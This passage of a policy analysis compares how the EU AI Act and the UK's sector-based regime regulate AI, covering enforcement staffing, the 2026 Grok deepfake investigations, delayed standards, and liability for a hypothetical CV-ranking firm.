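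These duties overlap with the AI Act more than the contrast between the two systems suggests. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for a European Parliament committee, found that deployers who must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights often have to do a data protection assessment too. It also found duplication between the AI Act and data protection law in their rules on transparency and logs. The study treats this duplication as a burden on European firms, but the overlap also means that Britain, which has data protection law but not the AI Act, already has part of what the Act requires.

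Data protection law also has rules on automated decisions. The version the UK inherited from the EU broadly prohibited decisions made solely by automated means if they had legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It made exceptions for decisions that were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule from February 2026. Organisations can now make such decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

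The 2025 Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". An employer must therefore offer the safeguards if its software rejects applicants without anyone reading their applications, but not if a manager reads each one and sometimes overrules the software. A manager who approves 200 rejections in five minutes is probably not meaningfully involved, though the boundary is uncertain and ministers can adjust it by regulations. The AI Act avoids some of this difficulty because a high-risk recruitment tool must allow for human oversight however much the employer relies on it.

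### Equality law and its limits

The Equality Act 2010 covers employers, landlords, shops, schools and public bodies in Great Britain, and Northern Ireland has its own equality laws. It protects people from discrimination on nine grounds, including age, disability, race and sex. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify the rule. An employer can break this law without intending to, and without knowing how its software works.

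A 2017 Supreme Court case, *Essop v Home Office*, shows how well UK equality law can suit opaque systems. Ethnic minority and older civil servants had passed a promotion test at lower rates than their colleagues, and nobody could explain why. The court ruled that the claimants had to show only that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered it themselves, not the reason for it. The employer then had to justify the test. The same reasoning should apply to a hiring model that no one fully understands. But a person rejected by software rarely has the figures for each group that the *Essop* claimants had.

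Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality in their work. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached it, because the force had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had withheld details of its training data as commercially confidential. The court said this might be understandable but did not excuse the police.

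Under the ruling, the police had to find out something the supplier knew, but equality law did not make the supplier tell them. A software company is generally liable under the Equality Act for its customer's discrimination only if it knowingly helped or induced the customer to discriminate. The AI Act would require the provider of a high-risk system to examine the system's data for bias and give customers information about its performance.

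Data protection law reaches developers more directly, as long as they handle personal data. In 2024 the UK regulator used this general law to audit companies that made or supplied AI recruitment tools, and issued almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. But a system that controls a power station may use no personal data, in which case the law doesn't apply to it. Even when developers do use personal data, neither law gives them a general duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities, document it for customers or report accidents.

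### Dorobantu's argument that the systems are converging

Soon after the European Parliament passed the Act in 2024, Cosmina Dorobantu argued in *EU and UK approaches to AI regulation* that the two approaches were "slowly converging towards a healthy middle". Dorobantu, who co-directs the public policy programme at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, accepts that they began as apparent opposites, with the EU's based on rules and the UK's on principles.

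In both systems, risk determines how strictly the rules or principles apply. This similarity does not show much, since aviation and food safety law also depend on risk. It matters more who judges the risk. EU legislators have listed the high-risk uses in advance, while in Britain each regulator decides for its own field.

Her point about legislation has held up less well. The UK government had said it would not put its principles into law "initially", which Dorobantu read as a clear signal that legislation might follow. By December 2026 the government still had not committed to a general AI law. On automated decisions, the UK has moved further from the EU's original rule.

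Dorobantu also observes that each side has borrowed from the other's structure. The EU added guidance for particular sectors, and the UK was building a central function to coordinate its regulators. As the changes to its machinery show, the EU has since borrowed much more than the UK, which still has no single coordinating body.

Her best evidence is standards, which she thinks both approaches rely on heavily. Britain's national standards body, BSI, still belongs to CEN and CENELEC, so British experts can help draft the standards that support the AI Act. However, EU rules exclude BSI from the main decisions on standards the Commission has requested. A recruitment company could follow EN 18286 in both places. In the EU, it would then be presumed to meet a binding duty. In Britain, which has no equivalent AI duty, following the standard might still reassure customers or help the company defend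 itself in a dispute.

### The differences that remain

The clearest difference is in duties before sale. Britain checks some products in advance, including medical devices and machinery, but a company can sell software that ranks job applicants or assesses benefit claims without first showing that it meets any AI-specific requirements. Customers may have to carry out a data protection assessment before using the software, and equality law applies once they use it. In the EU, the provider will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling such software, but only from December 2027, when the high-risk duties for these uses start.

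British law also requires less of developers. It mostly regulates the organisation that makes a decision about someone, and that organisation may be too small to demand information from its supplier. The AI Act places duties directly on the supplier, whatever the customer's bargaining power.

The EU also makes particular bodies responsible for applying the AI Act as a whole, though its system is less centralised than this suggests. Lewis and colleagues found it unclear whether a problem that a product regulator finds would reach the EU level through that sector's coordination group or through the national AI authority. The 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a national authority asks the office to act on one of these systems, the office has four months to say whether it will,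 and must give reasons if it declines. In the UK, a regulator that finds a fault outside its own field can refer it to another regulator, but no public body is responsible for making sure that anyone deals with it.

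## Who can enforce the rules: powers, money and skill

The AI Act assigns each of its duties to an authority, but in late 2026 some EU countries were still appointing their authorities. British regulators have existed for years, and one of them employs dozens of AI specialists, but each can act only within its own remit.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and to test the models itself. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

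*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for testing had 36 staff. Two months later the New York Times reported that the AI safety unit had about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The whole office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on research, industrial policy or international affairs.

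*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September. Its testing unit has little more than one member for each company. A request takes a day or two to draft, but a large developer can answer with thousands of pages, and the Commission needs staff who can tell which ones matter.

The office's workload has also grown, because it now supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, as well as general-purpose models and many of the systems their makers build on them. It can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to a lead scientific role, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The panel can advise the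 office and warn it about risks, but it can't run investigations.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. That was harsh, given that the powers were about two months old. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The staffing problem is harder to dismiss, because the companies being questioned can pay the same specialists far more.

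### National authorities

National authorities supervise most other AI systems. Each country had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates products on the market, and one notifying authority, which approves and oversees the outside bodies that assess some systems before sale. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only 8 of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

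The Commission's list of national authorities became more complete over the summer, but on 7 September several countries still had no designated authority and others were waiting for final approval, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa consults for companies on AI, so he has some interest in making enforcement sound urgent, but this point comes from the Commission's list.

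The delay matters even though the high-risk duties have not started, because the ban on using AI to read emotions at work has applied since February 2025. An employee whose employer breaks the ban can complain to the national authority, which can demand documents, data and, in some circumstances, source code. In a country with no authority, the employee has nobody to complain to under the Act.

The Act requires governments to give the authorities they name adequate funds and staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety, but it sets no minimum budget or headcount. Governments must report to the Commission on these resources every two years. A country can therefore add AI to an existing agency's duties and hire almost nobody, at least until someone challenges its claim that the agency's resources are adequate.

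Countries have also chosen different kinds of authority. For AI used by EU institutions, legislators picked the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which already oversees how those institutions handle personal data. According to a speech published by the EDPS (2026), many early commentators took this as a hint to national governments, but those governments chose differently, mainly because they had a whole market to supervise. Spain created a new AI agency, while Italy divided the work between its digital and cybersecurity agencies.

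Ireland kept its existing regulators and added a coordinator, the AI Office of Ireland. A 2026 law set out the office's functions, and in August the minister approved the seven members of its board (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board*, 2026). The office resembles the statutory coordinator that some reformers want for Britain, so Ireland may provide the first useful evidence on how well one works.

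### What the AI Board can do

The AI Board, which has a representative from each member country, is supposed to keep these national systems consistent. It gives advice, shares expertise and helps authorities cooperate, according to the European Commission, but it cannot order a national authority to open a case. It has met four times in each of the past two years.

At the AI Board's meeting on 17 September 2026, the Commission reported on its enforcement work, recent AI incidents and the new abilities of the most advanced models. Members also discussed the transparency duties, cooperation between market surveillance authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems before sale, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026).

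They also considered letting staff from national market surveillance authorities work temporarily at the EDPS. This would be a cheap way to spread skills, since an inspector could help with a real case in Brussels and take the experience home. It would help less in the countries that need it most, because an authority with three inspectors can hardly spare one for six months.

At the AI Board's November meeting, governments were still exchanging information on appointing market surveillance authorities. They also agreed to elect the Board's chair for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Irish government had chaired the autumn meetings because it held the EU Council's presidency, which rotates every six months. A longer term should help the Board follow up on unfinished work, though it gives the chair no power over a government that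 falls behind.

### Staff and budgets in the UK

Ofcom, the communications regulator, has around 100 technology experts, including about 60 in AI and machine learning. Andrew Breeze, one of its directors, gave these figures to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, according to an uncorrected transcript. Ofcom seems to have more AI specialists than the AI Office's safety unit.

The comparison makes Ofcom look somewhat stronger than it is. Its online safety work alone covers an estimated 150,000 services, or about 2,500 for each of its AI experts, and it also regulates broadcasting, telecoms and post. Ofcom has no powers over how companies build models, so it relies on AISI for knowledge of that work.

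The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) has much less money than the Financial Conduct Authority, which spends more than £750 million a year, raised from the firms it regulates. In 2012 the government set the EHRC's budget at £17.1 million, then the minimum it needed to do its legal duties, and the budget has not changed since. The commission's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described this as a 35 per cent cut over ten years and expected only a small increase in the next financial year. Meanwhile, the commission has taken on extra work, including on gender pay gaps.

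Under the UK approach, job applicants have no sector regulator, unlike bank customers, who have a well-funded one. They depend instead on regulators that cover the whole economy. For discrimination, that is the EHRC, which is short of money.

The government gave regulators £10 million in 2024 to develop their AI skills. Split equally among 13 regulators, that would be less than £800,000 each. The government also promised to ask regulators about their future needs before a spending review, but Stephenson said this never happened with the EHRC. Another witness complained that ministers had announced no plan to close the "significant gaps in regulatory capability and resourcing", according to a transcript published by the UK Parliament.

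William Malcolm, an executive director of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, told the committee that the ICO could always do more with more resources, but that its job was to concentrate on the cases where it could have the most effect. The ICO did not say it was short of money. It was about to gain powers to compel witnesses and to make a company pay an outside expert for a technical report. Making the company pay partly solves the problem of scarce specialists, but the ICO still needs people who can judge the quality of the report.

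An organisation must consult the ICO before some high-risk uses of personal data, but the ICO cannot veto them.

### Getting a wrong decision put right

Stephenson told the committee about an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the app's facial recognition software did not recognise him. The software was worse at recognising black faces. Equality law supported his claim, but the only way he could find to resolve the problem was to go to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support. The commission's budget is frozen, so it can support only a few people in this way.

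Her other example was HMRC, the tax authority, which used AI to look for people who were still claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 per cent of the cases, she said, the person had not left permanently. Some had flown out but come home across the Irish land border, so there was no record of a return flight. Each family could dispute its own case, but that would not fix the data used in the others. A regulator could have required HMRC to test the system before using it, but Stephenson said social security was one of the less well regulated fields.

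The AI Act would help more with the second kind of failure than with the first, because its high-risk duties cover systems that assess claims for public benefits. It also lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, which can order changes but does not award compensation. A driver in Paris would still need a court or a settlement to recover lost wages.

### Coordination between British regulators

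The UK's main forum for joint work between regulators is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose members are Ofcom, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority. They share knowledge, advise innovators together and collect evidence on new subjects such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The forum is voluntary and cannot give its members orders. The EHRC and the medicines regulator are not members, though the EHRC took part in one project on fairness in AI.

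Breeze told the committee that four members was "about right", partly because a larger group is harder to coordinate. A group of *n* bodies has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so four regulators have 6, 13 have 78, and the 19 Irish bodies that Lewis and his colleagues counted would have 171. Most of those pairs will rarely need to talk, but somebody has to know which pairs need to.

A central coordinator would reduce the 78 relationships between regulators to 13, one for each regulator, but a slow or badly staffed coordinator would delay all of them. Britain's existing central functions avoid that risk because they only give advice. Unver and Odusola-Stevenson point out that these functions have no statutory enforcement powers, so coordination depends on regulators' willingness and resources.

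### The Grok case

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people to undress them. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It cited "deeply concerning reports" of undressed images and "sexualised images of children", according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Other authorities followed within weeks.

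| Authority | Law | Case opened in 2026 | Companies investigated | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | 12 January | X | 10 per cent of worldwide revenue or £18 million |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January | X | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| ICO | UK data protection law | 3 February | X and xAI, Grok's developer | 4 per cent of worldwide turnover or £17.5 million |
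| Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | 17 February | X | 4 per cent of worldwide turnover or €20 million |

None of these authorities opened its case under a law specific to AI. Britain had no such law. The EU had the AI Act, but its transparency duties had not started, and its ban on nudifier apps did not take effect until 2 December, eleven months after the images spread.

The British investigations also exposed a gap in Ofcom's powers. The Online Safety Act covers search engines, pornography providers and services where users share content. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, where people posted the images, but it said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's separate app and website. Breeze told the committee that chatbots and image generators did not fall "squarely" within the online safety rules. The ICO could include xAI in its investigation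 because data protection law applies whatever kind of service a company runs. Malcolm said the two regulators were working on the matter together.

The first practical result came from X itself, which in January limited the image tool to paying subscribers and then announced that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. But in June, an investigation found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

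The formal cases have moved more slowly. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in mid-October, nine months after opening it. The same update covered X's first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terrorist content. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ofcom remained concerned about that content even though X was dealing with reports of it faster.

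An earlier EU case suggests how long enforcement may take. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, over misleading verification badges and a lack of transparency. The Act sets no deadline for ending such proceedings.

Britain also changed its rules while the investigations continued. In February the government brought into force a provision Parliament had passed the year before, making it an offence to create intimate images of adults without their consent. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. These rules apply whatever software made the images.

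A sector regulator started first on Grok, using a general law, which is a fair point in favour of the UK approach. But Grok's images were public and newspapers around the world covered them, so the problem was much easier to notice than bias in a hiring tool would be.

If the same thing happened in the EU now, the AI Office would be responsible for enforcing the AI Act's new ban, because Grok is part of a very large platform. The Commission's separate team for the Digital Services Act could also act against X over the same pictures. Both teams are part of the Commission, but each could still assume that the other is handling the problem. Uuk summarises an analysis of ChatGPT by Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher who thinks the main gap between the two laws is institutional. She wants the teams to connect their risk assessments and use a shared list of risks.

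### Pooled experts and specialists in each field

Suppose a country has 26 people who can properly test a large language model. If it divides them among 13 regulators, each gets two, which is too few for a difficult case. A central body could put ten on that case and then move them to another field. It could also offer more interesting work, which helps when it can't match the salaries at AI companies.

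The central team would know less about each field than the sector regulators do. It might set a strict rule because hospitals need it and then apply the rule to schools, where it would mostly add paperwork. Sector regulators also tend to hear about harm first, because hospitals and banks already report to them.

Neither arrangement deals well with a fault that begins in a shared model. A hospital may notice that its software has started leaving allergies out of patients' notes, but only the company that supplies the underlying model may be able to fix the fault. If the medicines regulator learns of it and the central body supervises the model, the two have to exchange evidence quickly. Software security partly solves this problem with a public catalogue that numbers each known vulnerability. A similar list of AI faults would let a bank regulator see that a hospital had already reported the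 same problem.

South Korea shows what can happen when regulators with overlapping powers disagree. In 2020 and 2021, its competition and communications regulators backed rival bills on online platforms, and neither became law. In March 2025, the competition regulator fined three mobile operators about 114 billion won ($78 million) for colluding over customers who switched networks. The operators said they had followed the communications regulator's guidance on excessive subsidies.

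That dispute was worse than ordinary duplication, because the firms said that obeying one regulator had led another to punish them. Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026, with the science ministry in the lead. The competition, privacy and communications authorities still have their own laws, so Korea will need a way to settle disagreements between regulators before firms act on conflicting advice.

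### The staff that sandboxes need

Sandboxes put extra pressure on the same experts. The AI Act originally required every member country to have at least one AI sandbox, where AI systems can be tested under supervision before sale, by 2 August 2026. Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, explains in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) that national authorities have to act as innovation adviser, guide to the Act, supervisor and enforcer all at once.

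Each of these jobs takes time from the others. Suppose an authority has six technical staff and each sandbox project occupies two of them for half a year. The authority can help six companies a year if it does nothing else, and three if half its staff work on investigations. The Act requires authorities to keep up with demand for sandbox places and give small firms priority. Ahern notes that sandboxes use a lot of resources to help a few participants, while simpler advice services can reach far more small firms, often sooner.

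About 70 per cent of EU countries already had a sandbox for financial technology in 2024. Ahern suggests that limited expertise, staff and money may explain why the others had none. Experience in finance will be of limited help, because an AI authority may also have to judge medical risks and discrimination in hiring.

National regulators may also set different standards for their sandboxes. If one accepts a simple bias test and another requires a stricter one, companies have a reason to apply to the first, a problem Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage". She wants the Commission and the AI Board to set common rules and guidance without running a central sandbox. This seems right, but it adds more work for the AI Office's staff, and the Board can only advise.

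### What each hybrid would need

Every hybrid needs some AI specialists at the centre and some in each sector, so it will probably need more of them in total than either system alone. The designs differ in where those specialists would work and in how cases could stall between regulators.

| Design | Staff it would need | Powers it would need | How two bodies could end up waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
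| Framework law: Hacker and colleagues | AI testers in each product authority | Access for sector authorities to data and documents from model suppliers | A device authority waits for the AI Office to examine a model, while the office waits for evidence from the device |
| Common rules and codes: Farmer and Parker | People in every regulator who can write and apply a code | Central power to issue a code if a regulator misses its deadline | A regulator waits for central guidance, while the centre waits for the regulator's draft |
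| Statutory coordinator: Gikay, Holmes, Unver and Odusola-Stevenson | A shared team of specialists that regulators can borrow | Power to demand information and choose a lead regulator | Two regulators each assume that the coordinator gave the case to the other |
| Single regulator: Joint Committee on Human Rights | A large new staff, including experts in medicine, finance and employment | Approval before release, inspection and fines | The AI regulator wants clinical approval first, and the medicines regulator wants AI approval first |

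The single regulator would be the hardest to staff. It would have to approve high-risk systems from the start, and the people who could do that already work for Ofcom, AISI or the companies it would regulate. Recruiting from Ofcom and AISI would give Britain a regulator with stronger powers but leave those two bodies with less expertise. The government could limit this loss by introducing approval one field at a time.

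A coordinator with a shared team would be cheaper. Forty specialists, about as many as the AI Office has in its safety unit, could help the EHRC examine a hiring tool and then help the medicines regulator investigate a diagnostic program. The regulators would still need enough knowledge to ask for the right help. They would also need money for work the specialists could not do for them, such as running the EHRC's court cases.

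Legislators could prevent much of the waiting by requiring the body that first receives a complaint to keep it until another accepts it in writing. They could also set a short deadline for accepting or refusing. The AI Office has four months to answer some requests from national authorities, which would be too long for a case like Grok, in which Ofcom and the ICO had both opened investigations within five weeks of New Year.

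## What firms and citizens can know in advance: legal certainty

Suppose a London firm sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs to one employer in Manchester and another in Munich. In late 2026, supporters of a general law would be only partly right to expect the firm to find Munich easier. The AI Act lists the firm's duties in one place and classifies its software as high-risk, while in Manchester the firm has to work out how several older laws apply to software. But the firm can't yet look up how to show that its software is accurate and fair enough to meet the Act.

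### Which recruitment tools are high-risk

CV ranking is one of the easier uses to classify. The Act names recruitment, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add practical examples. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the high-risk examples include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates, and the rules cover freelancers as well as employees.

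The draft also rules out some obvious ways of avoiding the high-risk class. The London firm's software stays in that class even if a manager makes the final decision, because the European Commission classifies a system by its purpose, which the manager's involvement doesn't change. Splitting the software into one module that extracts skills from CVs and another that sorts people by skill doesn't help if their combined output materially influences the decision. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service doesn't help either if the firm's advertisements show recruiters using the product.

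Other tools are harder to classify. A program that only puts CVs into a standard format can qualify for the Act's exemption for minor tasks. But the draft withdraws the exemption if the program feeds a ranking that materially influences how an employer treats an applicant, and sets no threshold for "materially". If the program omits a section on voluntary work and the ranking software then scores the applicant lower for inexperience, the formatting has arguably influenced the decision. The provider has to make the initial judgement, and its written reasons must also explain why the system doesn't profile anyone, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

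The guidelines aren't binding, so a national authority may later disagree. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, and that could take years. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* says national authorities can be expected to follow the guidelines, so firms have good reason to treat them as rules in the meantime.

### Late standards and guidance

Firms will find it harder to work out what the Act requires of a high-risk system. The system's training data must be "sufficiently representative" and its accuracy "appropriate", and European standards were supposed to turn such phrases into tests. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out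 in October 2026, and the others were still in development that month.

The London firm therefore has no standard for measuring bias. It must choose its own measure, and it may not find out that the authority in Germany would have chosen a different one until there is an investigation.

The guidelines on classification, due in February 2026, were late too. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* counted this as the second missed deadline and reported that officials wanted more time to take in comments from interested parties. The draft, which appeared on 19 May, covers only whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission planned separate guidelines on meeting the requirements and on how responsibility is divided between developers, suppliers and customers.

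### The postponement of 2026

The best argument for postponing the high-risk duties was that firms should not be fined for failing to meet standards that nobody had written. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that the Commission's proposal linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with a maximum delay of 16 months. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, with the duties for recruitment starting on 2 December 2027. This improved legal certainty, because under the Commission's proposal firms would not have known exactly when their duties would begin.

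Missing authorities were another reason. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) quotes Hanane Taidi, head of a trade association for testing companies, who warned that assessment bodies could not be officially approved until countries had set up their national structures. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers this more important than the late standards, because standards are voluntary and a provider can show compliance in other ways, while the Act can't work without national authorities to enforce it. Caroli is right about the law, but in practice a small firm without a standard has to pay someone to invent a test and defend it, so the late standards mattered too.

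In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the postponement gave firms more time but didn't fix the rules. She thinks the Act's difficulties come mainly from its design. The standards have to serve hospitals, police forces and schools, so one that works in one field may mean almost nothing in another. The 2026 amendments let a single outside body check a product under both the AI Act and its own sector's law, but few bodies have the expertise and official approval to do both. A firm that couldn't comply in August 2026 because there was no standard to follow may still be waiting for one in December 2027. She adds that complicated and uncertain rules favour companies with "enough lawyers, money and time" to work through them.

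Raposo goes too far in calling the changes "more cosmetic than real". She herself praises the new ban on AI-made intimate images, and the amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery towards its own sector's rules. One standard has appeared since she wrote. But her criticism fits the London firm well, because none of those changes helps it decide how to measure bias, and a standard written for every field may not help much either.

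The postponement also affected people who were not waiting for a standard. A firm that prepared for August 2026 spent the money 16 months early, while a competitor that did not prepare lost nothing. Both now have reason to wonder whether the next date will also be postponed. Until December 2027, applicants in Munich have no right under the Act to know that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. Even then, the firm's duties won't cover software that was already on the market unless its design changes significantly.

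### Fifteen interviews about the Act

Hacker and colleagues asked companies and campaigners how they were coping with the Act. In September and October 2025 they held a workshop with 15 participants and conducted 15 interviews, mostly by video, of 38 to 55 minutes each. They chose people from a range of organisations, including large companies such as SAP and BMW, small technology firms and civil society groups. Two researchers coded the transcripts and identified themes from the remarks instead of starting from a theory.

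Most of those interviewed supported the Act's aims. SAP, which would otherwise have to comply with 27 national laws, preferred a single European one. Their complaints were about what the Act meant for particular products. An industrial engineering company wanted to know when a system moves from limited to high risk, and said the promised examples had not arrived. BMW said the AI Act and the GDPR define biometric data differently. Jungheinrich, a forklift maker, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which a provider can't give customers all the information they need without knowing how they will use the system.

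Small firms were unsure how to test for discrimination without breaking data protection law. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data for this under strict conditions, so the difficulty was knowing how to meet them.

The study also shows how firms behave when they don't know what the law requires. Some avoided high-risk products altogether. Tiplu, which makes software for hospitals, had seen tenders asking suppliers to promise that a product "currently and in the future meets all legal requirements that may apply". A supplier can sign such a clause without either side learning anything useful from it. Other companies were putting off full compliance until someone could enforce the rules.

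Empion, a German company in the same line of business as the imaginary London firm, had started preparing early. Its head of research, Maria Zerhusen, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" and said documentation was simply good engineering. But her main concern was that the Act regulates the underlying technology as well as the people who use it. She feared it could become one of the biggest obstacles to innovation in European regulation. She also complained that firms that took the law seriously were at a disadvantage, because they were paying to comply while others ignored it.

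Civil society groups, by contrast, worried that vague exemptions would let providers classify their own systems as harmless. Jürgen Bering of the German civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte found it "somewhat problematic, even hypocritical" for businesses to contribute to delays and then cite those delays as a reason to reopen the law.

A sample this small can't show how common any of these experiences are. The German AI Association supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks, and companies had a reason to stress their difficulties while reform was under discussion. The interviews also predate the draft guidelines, which have since resolved some of the questions about classification. Zerhusen's remark that the requirements were feasible deserves some weight, because she was otherwise critical of the Act.

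### Gaps and unclear liability in the UK

When the London firm sells in Manchester, it has no high-risk list to check and no AI standard to wait for. It knows that no AI-specific duty applies before sale, but it is less certain who will be liable if something goes wrong afterwards.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions with witnesses, found that Britain relies on laws written for particular harms and sectors, which leaves gaps between them. Even people who know that AI has affected them lack effective ways to challenge the result, which the committee thought endangered the right to an effective remedy. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had told the committee that AI in the UK is regulated "only incidentally and not well", according to Computer Weekly.

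The committee complains that developers pass liability on to weaker customers, and the London firm could do the same. Its standard contract could leave the Manchester employer to bear the whole cost of a discrimination claim, although only the London firm has seen the training data. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

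In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, barristers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. The taskforce found that English law could resolve most disputes without new legislation, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. The statement isn't law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, so a firm's lawyers can reasonably rely on it.

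The statement is more useful to the two businesses than to the applicant. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that contracts will probably decide most questions of who bears the loss, and that negligence law will apply where there is no contract. That helps the London firm and the Manchester employer draft their agreement, but the applicant has no contract with either. According to the Law Gazette, the taskforce also accepted that "liability gaps" may arise where it is hard to prove what caused the harm. Judges may therefore know which rule applies but lack the evidence to apply it.

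British firms also can't tell whether a general AI law is coming. The government promised in the King's Speech of July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models, but Rijo notes that it had not introduced a bill more than two years later. A recruitment firm might fall outside such a law, but it has to plan without knowing whether it will.

### The CV software under three systems

In one possible hybrid system, a short UK statute would require sellers of recruitment software to test it for bias, keep records and give customers the results, and would require employers to tell applicants about the software. A recruitment code would explain how to meet each duty, and a firm that followed the code would be protected from fines.

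| Question | EU law from December 2027 (Munich) | UK law now (Manchester) | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the firm do before sale? | Test, document and assess the software, register it, and appoint a representative in the EU | Nothing specific to AI, though data protection law applies if it handles personal data | Meet the statute's duties, most easily by following the code |
| Who could stop the software? | The German market surveillance authority | Nobody before sale; afterwards, mainly the data protection regulator | A lead regulator named in the statute |
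| What must a rejected applicant prove? | Facts that suggest discrimination, with an explanation from the employer | Facts that suggest discrimination, perhaps without knowing that software was involved | The same facts, with figures that the code makes available |

In February 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. The order applied to the employer and the trusts it worked with, so the supplier could keep selling its equipment elsewhere. A German market surveillance authority will be able to order a product off the market, which also protects applicants at other employers. The Munich employer's works council may block the product's use there before the authority acts, because German law requires the council's consent to the company's selection guidelines,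 including any drawn up with AI.

The two systems differ less in what the applicant has to prove than in the other rows of the table. Suppose a 55-year-old suspects that the software scores older people lower. Under both EU directives and Britain's Equality Act, if she can show facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. In either country, the difficulty for her is finding those facts.

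In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a black postman had applied for more than 30 other jobs with his employer and been turned down. The UK Supreme Court held that he still had to prove the initial facts, and that Royal Mail's failure to call the people who rejected him as witnesses did not have to count against it. The Manchester applicant can use data protection law to request her own score but not everyone else's, and a single low score proves little. Until Parliament abolished the procedure in 2014, she could have sent the employer a statutory questionnaire, and a tribunal could have drawn conclusions from evasive answers.

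EU law was only slightly more helpful to Galina Meister, an engineer rejected by a German software company. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to find out whether the company had hired somebody else, though the company's refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence against it. Article 86 of the AI Act will improve on this by letting the Munich applicant ask for a clear explanation of the software's role and the main reasons for the decision. She still won't have a right to the results for each age group, so she may need help from an equality body, which can ask for the software's documentation. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost job opportunity.

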